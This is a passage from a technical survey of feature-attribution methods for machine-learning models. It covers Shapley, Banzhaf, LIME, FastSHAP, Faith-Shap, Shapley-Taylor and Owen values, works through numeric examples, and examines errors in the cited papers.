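They compare three lists of scores, removing one feature at random for infidelity and selecting the two highest-scoring features for the other criteria.

| Scores for features 1–4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

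Each list does better on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. The calculation involves no sampling, so better estimates wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The model isn't especially unusual either, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

Requiring completeness would not resolve this either. None of the lists sums to 20, but adding 0.5 to every score in the first and 2.5 to every score in the others makes all three do so. Each list keeps the same top two features, and the infidelities become 0.25, 21.75 and 24.25, in the same order as before.

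Shanklin and colleagues conclude that describing an explanation as "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims. They rewrite eight existing criteria in terms of three choices: which inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the comparisons. They advise justifying these choices by the explanation's form, governing rules and purpose, and reporting the justification with the result.

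Shanklin and colleagues try this on the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse, which have to state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the approved applicant should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice is supposed to show where the refused application fell short.

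Joint effects are harder to attribute. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives each of the first two factors 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. If an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so both score zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which method to use. For an applicant looking for an error in the record, the credit history example is a serious objection to dividing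 joint effects equally.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Most of the tests so far run the model on inputs with parts missing, and a model trained on whole photographs or sentences may respond to these oddly. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval region for a balloon when it is restored to a plain grey canvas, so they use a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. A fall in the output can come from the loss of evidence the model was using or from the gap itself.

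*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes several responses. ROAR retrains the model on data with the features removed, so that the model has been trained on inputs with such gaps. Later work on a procedure called ROAD showed that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class, and ROAD fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining the model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) suggests that a variant of ROAR for text may have a similar leak, and instead fine-tunes the model on masked inputs before explaining it.

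Retraining also changes what the test measures. If two features carry the same information and the original model uses only one, a model retrained without it can switch to the other. Accuracy then hardly falls, so the feature the original model relied on looks unimportant.

Masking scores are hard to compare between models because a difference may reflect how each model reacts to masks as well as how well its explanations fit. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) concludes that measures based on repeated masking are generally unsuitable for comparing the interpretability of different language models.

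A high score can also come from a part of the network that the original prediction did not use. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) presents a method that optimises the insertion curve directly. The method scored highest on insertion for every architecture tested, but its maps were fragmented and noisy, and it could induce the target prediction from an all-black image.

To find out how, they switched off the channels in a late layer that mattered most for the unmasked image, one by one, until the model's confidence had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. In convolutional networks, the insertion score kept about 80% of its value, so most of it came from other internal features. Changing the method to block updates that push activations away from their values on the original image restored much of the dependence on those channels.

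### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

People often use scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed a little. For example, an applicant may take a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, complete and linear scores cannot support this inference.

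The theorem concerns an input x, a feature j with a continuous range of values, and a neighbourhood of radius δ around x_j. It has four hypotheses:

- **Completeness.** This must hold for every model, input and baseline distribution, with the average output over the distribution as the baseline output.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.
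- **A baseline that reaches outside the neighbourhood.** The baseline distribution gives feature j a value more than δ away from x_j with positive probability, within a range where the model can vary.
- **A rich enough class of models.** The class includes functions that behave in either of the two ways under comparison near x_j and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large networks with ReLU units, which compute piecewise linear functions, meet this condition.

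A user wants to know which of two behaviours the model has near x, such as rising or falling as the feature increases, and sees only the scores. The user may apply any decision rule, including a random one. Let *specificity* be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and *sensitivity* the same for the second. The theorem is

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

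Tossing a coin without looking at the scores already achieves a total of 1.

Two models that depend only on a feature t show why. Let the input be t = 3, the baseline be t = 0 and the neighbourhood be the range from 2 to 4. Model A returns t. Model B returns 2t up to t = 2 and 6 − t after that. Both return 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Any complete and linear method must therefore give t a score of 3 and every other feature zero, in both models. But a small increase in t from the input raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

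The general proof uses the same construction. Any behaviour near x_j can be extended outside the neighbourhood with a line of adjustable slope. Changing the slope changes the average output over the baseline distribution, and therefore the score, without changing the behaviour near x_j, so the slope can be chosen to give any desired score. Two models with different behaviours near x_j can therefore have identical scores, and any decision rule based on the score chooses the second behaviour with the same probability h for both. Its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity at most h.

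The result arises because the score compares the input with a distant baseline, while the question is about the input's immediate surroundings. Neither model in the example contains an interaction, so the result does not depend on how a method divides joint effects, and no way of resolving grouping conflicts can prevent it. It also does not require correlated features.

The Shapley value is both complete and linear, so the theorem's axioms are consistent. Sarpong and Commey are mistaken to describe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. All complete and linear methods also agree about models A and B, and none of them can distinguish the two models.

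The theorem is a worst-case result, and a single unfavorable pair of models is enough to prove it, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages. For models of the form a·tⁿ − t, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they derive that the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope at t = 1 at least a quarter of the time. Their proof requires the baseline distribution to have mean zero, but they leave this condition out of the proposition. With n = 2 and a fixed baseline of 0.95, close to the input, the signs differ less than 1% of the time.

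The experiments are better evidence about trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 test inputs per network. They tested how well the attributions predicted whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every case, and so was Integrated Gradients, a complete method that averages gradients along a line from the baseline to the input. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

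The theorem doesn't directly cover on/off features, which have no neighbourhood to examine, but similar inferences about them can still fail. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. In the model 2·z1 − 4·z1·z2, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 2 − 4/2 = 0, yet switching it on changes the output from 0 to 2 if feature 2 is off and to −2 if feature 2 is on.

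Despite the theorem, the standard methods correctly describe the model if it is known to be linear. For any one differentiable model, the gradient also describes how the output responds to sufficiently small changes in the input. How small the changes must be depends on the model, so the paper's proposition that one radius works for a whole class of differentiable models is too strong. For any radius fixed in advance, there can be a function that is flat at the input but bends within that radius.

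A user can also test whether the output depends on a feature near x by querying the model directly at random nearby values and checking whether the output changes. If the model's slope is bounded, the chance of missing a real effect shrinks geometrically with the number of queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

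## Fitting additive scores by regression

Linear regression can find the scores whose sums predict the model's outputs on masked inputs with the smallest error. Each of the 2ⁿ masks is a data point, the on/off states of the features are the explanatory variables, and the fitted coefficients are the scores. Several well-known attribution methods solve this problem and differ mainly in how they weight the masks.

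### The weights that give Shapley values

With a constant φ₀ and a weight w(S) for each set of present features, the problem is to minimise

Σ w(S) · [ v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φ(i) ]²,

where the outer sum runs over all sets S and the inner one over the features in S. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, showed that the solution is the Shapley values if

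w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k features. For the empty and the full set the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, so the fit must be exact there. This forces φ₀ = v(∅) and makes the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅). Completeness is therefore a constraint on the regression, not something the data favour.

Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in 1988, which Lundberg and Lee found while preparing their paper. The 2025 thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* reproves the theorem and corrects the 2017 proof where necessary.

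The weights are largest for very small and very large sets. With ten features, a set of one has a weight of 1/10 and a set of five has a weight of 1/700. The Shapley value treats every set size as equally likely to precede a feature, and there are 252 sets of five but ten sets of one, so each set of five gets a much smaller weight.

Solving the full problem takes 2ⁿ runs of the model. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP instead samples masks with probabilities proportional to the weights and solves the regression on that sample under the same two constraints. Covert and Lee (*Improving KernelSHAP*, 2020) could not prove that this estimate is unbiased, so they derived an unbiased version. They ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from census data. The original had almost no bias and much lower variance than the unbiased version, so they recommend the original. They also found that sampling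 each mask together with its complement speeds up convergence.

The constraints depend only on v(∅) and v(N), so KernelSHAP's scores sum correctly no matter how few masks it has sampled. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the estimate has converged.

### What the constraints cost

With three features, the formula gives all six sets between the empty and the full one the same weight, 1/3. In the running example, the Shapley values therefore come from an unweighted fit that has to be exact at the empty and full sets. Relaxing these two constraints one at a time shows how much each worsens the fit.

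| Where the fit must be exact | Scores | Constant | Sum of scores | Squared error over all 8 sets | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty and full set (Shapley) | 6, 4, 2 | 0 | 12 | 124 | 0.03 |
| Empty set only | 4.25, 2.25, 0.25 | 0 | 6.75 | 50.5 | 0.60 |
| Nowhere (Banzhaf) | 5.5, 3.5, 1.5 | −2.5 | 10.5 | 38 | 0.70 |

The Shapley values predict too high an output on all six intermediate sets, and no other complete list would do much better. Each feature is present in three of those sets, so any scores that sum to 12 predict an average output of 6 across the six. The model's average output there is only 1.67, because most of its output appears only when all three features are on.

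Removing both constraints and weighting all eight sets equally gives the Banzhaf values. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves this for any value function and gives the matching constant, which is the average output minus half the sum of the scores. Here the constant is 2.75 − 5.25 = −2.5. As with the shifted Shapley predictions, most of the improvement comes from the constant. However, the Banzhaf fit predicts −2.5 at the baseline, where the output is 0, and 8 at the full input, where the output is 12.

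Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) give a shorter proof in *Kernel Banzhaf*. They code each feature as +½ when present and −½ when absent. Across all masks, the codes of different features are uncorrelated, so the regression can calculate each score separately, as the average output with the feature minus the average output without it. For feature 1, this is 22/4 − 0 = 5.5.

Their algorithm solves the regression on a sample of masks. On eight datasets with 8 to 241 features, its error was typically about a tenth that of earlier sampling methods, or less, for the same number of model runs. On the Adult census data, its median relative squared error was 0.0006, compared with 0.0116 and 0.0482 for the two alternatives.

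They also propose measuring how far v is from additive with γ, the squared error of the fit divided by the sum of the squared fitted values. This doesn't work as described, because their regression has no constant. For the additive model v = z1, the fitted values are ±½, the outputs are 0 and 1, and γ is 1 instead of 0. Subtracting the average output from v before fitting fixes this. γ is then (1 − R²)/R², which is 0 for an additive model and 0.42 for the running example.

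### Merging features under the Banzhaf value

Under the Banzhaf value, a merged pair of features scores the sum of its members' scores, a property game theorists call *2-efficiency*. In the example, merging features 1 and 2 creates a unit that adds 6 without feature 3 and 12 with it. The unit's score is the average, 9, which equals the sum of the two features' separate scores (5.5 + 3.5).

The reason is that the pair's joint contribution can be split in two ways, by adding feature 1 first or feature 2 first. Averaging the two splits gives equal weight to each feature's contribution with its partner absent and with its partner present, and those are the Banzhaf weights. In a group of three, averaging over orders does not weight every subset of partners equally, so the argument fails.

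The merger also raises the score of the feature left out, feature 3, from 1.5 to 3. If feature 3 then joins the unit, the new total is 9 + 3 = 12, so this second merger also preserves the sum of the two scores it combines. The total is higher than the original 10.5 only because the first merger raised feature 3's score.

### LIME as a local fit

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which gives more weight to masks that leave the input nearly intact. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the input and σ is a width the analyst chooses. To keep the explanation short, LIME allows at most K features to have non-zero scores and selects them with lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. The fit need not be exact at the input or the baseline.

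Suppose D² is the number of removed features, each removed feature divides the weight by nine, and the regression uses every mask once with no limit on K. The scores in the example are then 10.46, 8.46 and 4.86, with a constant of −11.99. This fit predicts 11.8 at the input, where the output is 12, but −12 at the baseline, where it is 0. A narrower width brings the scores closer to the occlusion scores of 12, 10 and 6, and a very large width brings them closer to the Banzhaf values. (LIME's own sampling first draws how many features to keep, which changes the effective weights.)

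Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are heuristic, so its scores violate completeness, consistency or both. Consistency means that a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more to some sets and less to none. The version above lacks completeness but satisfies consistency, because each score is a weighted average of the feature's contributions.

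Some uses don't need completeness. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This showed that the classifier could not be trusted, whatever the scores summed to. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest measuring how well the linear fit reproduces the sampled outputs and showing the result to the user. I think this is good advice for every method here.

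### Forcing the scores to sum correctly

Approximate Shapley values often don't sum to the right total. FastSHAP is an example. Instead of solving a regression for each input, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a neural network to produce all the scores in one pass, using the weighted squared error as its loss. They correct the network's scores by dividing the missing amount equally:

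corrected φ(i) = φ(i) + (1/n) · [ v(N) − v(∅) − Σ φ(j) ], summed over all features j.

In the running example, fitting the six intermediate sets with the constant fixed at 0 but no constraint on the total gives best scores of 3.2, 1.2 and −0.8. These sum to 3.6, which is 8.4 short of the required total of 12. Dividing the 8.4 equally adds 2.8 to each score and gives 6, 4 and 2, the exact Shapley values.

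The shift works for any number of features. Covert and Lee write the constrained solution as the unconstrained one plus a shift, which is the same for every feature because the weights treat all features alike. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) argues that FastSHAP needs this shift because its objective is biased. That is right if training doesn't constrain the total, since even a perfect network would then learn 3.2, 1.2 and −0.8.

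The shift brings the scores closer to the Shapley values but makes their predictions of the model's outputs much worse. On the six intermediate sets, the squared error rises from 6.4 to 124.

For estimates that come from elsewhere, Jethani and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. The shift moves the list of scores perpendicularly onto the plane of complete lists, which contains the true Shapley values, so it cannot take the list farther from those values. (The formula in their appendix has the wrong sign, but the one in the main text is correct.) The guarantee covers the list as a whole, not each score. For example, a model of four features that returns 12·z1·z2·z3 ignores the fourth. Its Banzhaf values are 3, 3, 3 and 0, and the shift turns them into 3.75, 3.75, 3.75 and 0.75. The Shapley values are 4, 4, 4 and 0, so the shifted list is closer overall, but the ignored feature now has a positive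 score.

Jethani and colleagues measured the mean distance to the Shapley values with and without the shift.

| Use of the shift | Census data, 12 features | Bankruptcy data, 96 features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0501 | 0.0408 |
| After training only | 0.0406 | 0.0407 |
| During and after training | 0.0229 | 0.0295 |

On the bankruptcy data, most of the improvement came from training with the constraint, and correcting the totals afterwards made almost no difference. The resulting network was accurate for the computation it required. KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model runs per explanation to match it on these two datasets and a third about news articles.

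### Adding scores for sets of features

No choice of weights lets an additive function reproduce joint effects. The alternative is to fit a richer function that has a score E(T) for every set T of at most ℓ features:

v(S) ≈ Σ E(T), summed over all T ⊆ S with |T| ≤ ℓ.

This is a polynomial of order ℓ in the on/off variables. Order 1 gives the additive function from before, and order 2 adds a score for each pair of variables.

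The Shapley axioms extend to such scores, with linearity and symmetry almost unchanged. The dummy axiom requires a zero score for any set that contains a feature the model ignores, and completeness requires the scores of all non-empty sets to sum to v(N) − v(∅). At order 1, only the Shapley value satisfies these axioms, but from order 2 on, many rules do.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, restore uniqueness by requiring the scores to solve the regression for some choice of weights. The weights must be positive everywhere and finite except possibly at the empty and full sets. Each axiom then restricts them:

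- Linearity holds for any weights.
- Symmetry holds exactly when a set's weight depends only on its size.
- Completeness holds exactly when the empty and full sets have infinite weight.
- With those conditions in place, the dummy axiom leaves only the Shapley weights.

The resulting rule, Faith-Shap, has a closed form in terms of the interaction coefficients. The score of a set S with |S| = s is

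E(S) = a(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−s) · [ s/(ℓ + s) ] · C(ℓ, s) · Σ [ C(t − 1, ℓ) / C(t + ℓ − 1, ℓ + s) ] · a(T),

where the sum runs over all T that contain S and have t > ℓ members. Each interaction too large for the polynomial is spread over its subsets of up to ℓ features.

At order 2, the only such interaction in the running example is the three-way one, with coefficient 6. The factor for a single feature is −(1/3) · 2 · (1/4) = −1/6, so each feature's adjustment is 6 · (−1/6) = −1. The factor for a pair is (2/4) · 1 · 1 = 1/2, so each pair's adjustment is 3. Adding these adjustments to each set's own coefficient gives 1, −1 and −1 for the features, and 7, 3 and 3 for the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. These scores sum to 12. The predictions are off by 1 on each of the six intermediate sets, for a squared error of 6 and an R² of 0.95.

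Faith-Banzhaf instead weights all sets equally and replaces completeness with an extension of 2-efficiency. Its R² is 0.96. Requiring completeness lowered R² from 0.70 to 0.03 at order 1, but it barely lowers it here.

The scores predict well together, but individual scores become harder to interpret because they don't correspond to terms in the model. Features 2 and 3 each have a score of −1, although adding either one never lowers the output. The pair {1, 3} has a score of 3, although features 1 and 3 interact only when feature 2 is present.

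### Two other interaction indices

The *Shapley-Taylor index*, introduced in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019), adds an axiom that an interaction among more than ℓ features contributes nothing to sets smaller than ℓ, so all of it goes to the sets of size ℓ. Each set T smaller than ℓ receives only its own coefficient a(T). At order 2, a pair's score is its joint effect when the features that come before both members are present, averaged over all orderings of the features.

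The older *Shapley interaction index* treats the pair as a single unit in the order and averages its joint effect in the same way. For single features, it equals the Shapley value.

| Index at order 2 | Features 1, 2, 3 | Pairs {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | Sum of scores | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 1, −1, −1 | 7, 3, 3 | 12 | 0.95 |
| Faith-Banzhaf (constant 0.75) | 0.5, −1.5, −1.5 | 7, 3, 3 | 10.5 | 0.96 |
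| Shapley-Taylor | 2, 0, 0 | 6, 2, 2 | 12 | 0.91 |
| Shapley interaction | 6, 4, 2 | 7, 3, 3 | 25 | −2.83 |

The Shapley interaction index does badly because its single-feature scores already sum to the output, 12, before the pair scores are added. The pair scores are still correct averages of joint effects, but they aren't meant to be added to the Shapley values. A user who adds them anyway will get a total of 25.

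Shapley-Taylor is a closer competitor to Faith-Shap. It predicts the output exactly for each feature on its own, while Faith-Shap is off by 1 for all three. On pairs, Shapley-Taylor is off by 2 and Faith-Shap by 1.

Tsai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a team of 11 people. A person working alone produces nothing. In a team of two or more, each person contributes 1 and each pair reduces output by p through poor cooperation. With p = 0.2, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the formula. Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair zero, because a person alone produces nothing and the full team's output is 11 − 0.2 · 55 = 0, which leaves nothing to distribute. Yet teams of five or six produce 3, which the scores don't reflect. This seems to me a serious weakness in an explanation of the whole function, though Faith-Shap's 0.95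 is wrong for a person working alone.

Tsai and colleagues' second example is less one-sided. Eleven family members can each decide to run a wind turbine. One turbine earns 3 because the family already owns it, and k ≥ 2 turbines earn 2k − 2·ln(k + 1) in total. (The printed formula has a sign error, but the reported scores match this one.) Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.07, and Shapley-Taylor gives each pair −0.29. Tsai and colleagues expect a positive score because building turbines together is cheaper. But the second turbine lowers the total from 3 to 1.8, so two members earn less than one would alone. From the third turbine on, each addition brings in more than the one before. Which sign is more useful depends on whether the reader cares about small or large groups.

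### Faith-Shap on trained models

Tsai and colleagues tested Faith-Shap on a BERT language model that classified film reviews and on a tree-based model of a Portuguese bank's marketing data. They counted the model runs needed to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001.

| Index | Film reviews, 15 words | Bank data, 17 features |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
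| Shapley interaction | 3,960 | 10,422 |

Here the error is the distance from each index's own exact values. The comparison shows that regression estimates its target faster than sampling random orders does, but not that the target explains BERT better. Only the regression included a penalty that pushes small scores towards zero, which may also account for part of its advantage.

The examples from the reviews are plausible. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair scored 0.818. "Only good" scored −0.375 in a negative review, although each word had a positive score on its own. In another negative review, "headache" and "instead" scored 0.396 as a pair. Both words lowered the predicted probability of a positive review, but together by less than the sum of their separate effects.

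At order 2, each of these 15-word texts already requires 120 scores. For long texts, methods such as SPEX search for the few interactions that matter instead of fitting a score to every pair.

### Does the loss hide the conflict?

Zheng and colleagues say Faith-Shap uses a squared loss to "alleviate" grouping conflicts rather than explain them. This is inaccurate, because the loss compares the members' scores with v(S), the output when only the group is present, not with the group's score after merging.

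Faith-Shap does not remove the gap either. At order 1 it is the Shapley value, so it has the same conflicts. At order 2, the scores inside the group {1, 2} sum to 1 − 1 + 7 = 7. After the group is merged into one unit, only two units remain, so a polynomial of order 2 fits exactly and gives the group a score of 6.

The fit also leaves a residual that anyone can calculate and report. An analyst who publishes the running example's Shapley values with the R² of 0.03 makes clear that the scores leave out interactions. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) proposes a related check, which treats the Shapley values as a projection of the value function and calculates what the projection leaves out. The paper recommends this residual as a warning to practitioners who might read too much into the scores.

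Zheng and colleagues are right about the limits of what R² can explain. An R² of 0.03 shows that the additive scores miss most of the variation, but not which features interact. Faith-Shap's pair scores don't reliably identify the interacting features either, since {1, 3} and {2, 3} each get a score of 3 from an interaction that needs all three features. Finding the source requires the interaction coefficients.

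## Fixing the groups in advance so that scores add up at every level

When an analyst already knows which groups matter, such as the three kinds of debt in the loan example, the scores only have to add up for those groups, not for every possible merger. The *Owen value*, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1977, guarantees this by building the groups into the calculation.

### Dividing twice

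The Owen value averages only over orders that add each group's features consecutively, whereas the Shapley value uses every order. With the groups {1, 2} and {3}, four of the six orders remain. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains this restriction as an assumption that some coalitions would never form in practice.

| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
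| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

For the general formula, let there be m groups, and let feature i belong to a group G with g members. H is any set of the other groups, U(H) is the set of all features in them, and S is any subset of G without i. Then

Ω(i) = Σ Σ [ |H|! · (m − |H| − 1)! / m! ] · [ |S|! · (g − |S| − 1)! / g! ] · [ v(U(H) ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(U(H) ∪ S) ],

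summed over all H and S. The first factor is the share of group orders in which exactly the groups in H come before G, and the second is the same share for the members of G.

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, print incorrect weights. The first factor should be 1/m divided by the binomial coefficient C(m − 1, |H|), but they multiply by the coefficient, and they make the same error in the second factor. The error has no effect when there are two groups of at most two features each, because every coefficient is then 1. Their formula for the ordinary Shapley value has the same error and would give the running example scores of 10, 6 and 2, which sum to 18 instead of 12.

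The Owen value divides each interaction coefficient a(T) equally among the groups with members in T, then divides each group's share equally among those members. With groups {1, 2} and {3}, each group gets 3 of the three-way coefficient of 6, so features 1 and 2 get 1.5 each. Feature 1's score is 2 + 4/2 + 1.5 = 5.5.

We can show that the members' scores sum to the group's score by first holding H fixed. The sum over S is then feature i's Shapley value in a game among only the members of G, with the features in U(H) already present. By completeness, these Shapley values sum to v(U(H) ∪ G) − v(U(H)), which is what the group contributes when all its members are added together. Averaging this over H with the first set of weights gives the group's Shapley value in the merged game.

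For groups of two, *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (Takada and Shingaki, 2026) gives the formula for each member's score. The outputs with only one member present have a plus sign in one score and a minus sign in the other, so they cancel when the two scores are added.

The proof needs completeness only within the group, so *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves the same property for a wider family of rules, which use the Shapley value within groups but may use another rule between them. The Banzhaf-Owen value, which *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) compares with the Owen value, does not always have this property because it also uses Banzhaf weights within groups, and those may not give the right total when a group has three or more members.

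### Where the conflict goes

The Owen value removes the grouping conflict only for the chosen groups. The merged Shapley score is 9 for {1, 2}, 7 for {1, 3} and 5 for {2, 3}. The last three columns below show how much the sum of each pair's scores exceeds the pair's merged score.

| Groups | Scores of features 1, 2, 3 | Gap for {1, 2} | Gap for {1, 3} | Gap for {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley) | 6, 4, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
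| {1, 2}, {3} | 5.5, 3.5, 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 5.5, 5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| {1}, {2, 3} | 7, 3.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The gaps sum to 3 in every row, as they would for any complete list of scores. Each feature belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' sums always total 2 · 12 = 24, while the merged scores total 21. Reducing one gap therefore increases the total of the other two by the same amount.

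Feature 1 scores 5.5 or 7 depending on how the analyst groups the features, even though the model, input and baseline are the same. The difference can be much larger. In the earlier eleven-word example, grouping ten of the words raises the eleventh's share from 1/11 to 1/2. The rule also breaks ordinary symmetry. The three features play identical roles in the term 6·z1·z2·z3, but with the groups {1, 2} and {3} they get 1.5, 1.5 and 3 from it.

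Each grouping makes the summed scores slightly worse at predicting outputs over all eight sets, raising their squared error from 124 to 127. On sets that contain each group entirely or not at all, the error falls, for instance from 20 to 18 with the groups {1, 2} and {3}. The Owen value is therefore slightly better for a user who only switches whole groups on and off, and slightly worse for other users.

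When a model's interactions involve at most two features, the Owen and Shapley values are equal for every grouping, because both methods split each pair's coefficient equally between its two features, whether or not they share a group.

For other models, someone has to justify the choice of groups. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, a tutorial on house prices, sets up two hierarchies for the same eight features. One groups average occupancy with the number of rooms and the age of the house, and the other with income and population. Both are sensible, and nothing in the model favors one over the other.

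### Trees of groups

Groups can contain smaller groups. The Partition Explainer in the SHAP software library takes a binary tree, in which every group splits into two until single features remain, and applies the Owen value at each level. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the calculation as a recursion. Let Q be the features already present and T the part of the tree under examination. If T splits into T₁, which contains feature i, and T₂, then

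Ω(i; Q, T) = ½ · Ω(i; Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ · Ω(i; Q, T₁).

If T does not split any further, each of its features gets [v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q)]/|T|.

In the tree that first separates {1} from {2, 3}, feature 2 gets a score of 3.5, as in the table. When feature 1 is present, feature 2 adds 4 if it comes before feature 3 and 10 if it comes after, for an average of 7. It adds nothing when feature 1 is absent, so its score is the average of 7 and 0.

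A group's total depends only on outputs with the whole group present or the whole group masked. SHAP recommends the method for correlated features because masking only part of a tightly linked group can produce an input unlike any in the data. Dividing the total among the group's members still requires such partial masking. The total can also depend on unrealistic inputs if the tree places a correlated feature outside the group.

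The shape of the tree affects the scores too. If four features matter only together, a balanced tree gives each 1/4 of the joint effect, while a tree that splits off one feature at a time gives them 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

Each split requires two new model runs, one for each half added to Q, and leaves four smaller problems, because each half needs scoring with the other present and with it absent. For a balanced tree of depth d, the number of runs is therefore

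a(d) = 4·a(d − 1) + 2, with a(0) = 0,

which gives 2(4^d − 1)/3. (The closed form in the ShapBPT paper has d − 1 in place of d and gives zero runs for one split.) A balanced tree with n features has depth log₂ n, so the cost grows with n². That is far below 2ⁿ, but an image of 224 × 224 pixels would still need around 1.7 billion runs.

Programs therefore stop early. They start with the whole image and repeatedly split the region with the largest total score until they have used a fixed number of model runs. They then divide each unsplit region's score equally among its pixels. Because a split only redistributes a region's score, the total is correct after any number of runs, so, as with KernelSHAP, a correct total doesn't show that the scores have settled. A region whose strong positive and negative parts cancel has a total near zero, so the program may never split it.

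Equal sharing is easier to accept for neighbouring pixels than for unrelated table columns. SHAP's *Partition explainer* tutorial gives this as the reason the library uses the method by default only for text and images.

A larger budget brings the scores closer to the tree's Owen values, not to the Shapley values, although Rashid and colleagues call the results Shapley values. In the running example, the scores 7, 3.5 and 1.5 are exact. Owen and Shapley values were close in SHAP's tutorial. They can differ only through interactions among three or more features, so this suggests that such interactions were weak or cancelled out.

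SHAP's newer Coalition Explainer accepts groups with any number of subgroups, but the computation at each level doubles with every additional sibling. In the tutorial, it reproduced the exact Shapley values when given a flat list of features. This took 25 seconds, compared with 10 for the standard exact method and 2 for a binary tree prepared in advance.

### Groups drawn from the image

The Partition Explainer's standard tree for images cuts rectangles in half along their longer side, so an object that straddles the cuts takes many splits to isolate. ShapBPT and O-Shap instead build the tree from the image's content.

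ShapBPT starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

(colour range)² · area · √perimeter,

where the squared range is a sum over the colour channels and all three quantities describe the merged region. The tree doesn't depend on the model. O-Shap first finds edges in the image, which enclose the smallest segments. It then shows the model each segment alone and merges neighbours that produce similar outputs.

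In the running example, O-Shap's rule would merge features 2 and 3 because each returns 0 by itself. A weakness of the rule is that it can't distinguish irrelevant background from a part of an object that counts only in combination with other parts, so it may put the two in one group.

Zhou and colleagues say their tree guarantees that if the model recognises a class in a segment, it also recognises it in every larger segment containing that one. They prove this by assuming that the output for a merged segment is the average of the outputs for its parts. But a model could return 1 for each of two segments alone and 0 for the pair. Their rule would merge the two segments, and the guarantee would fail.

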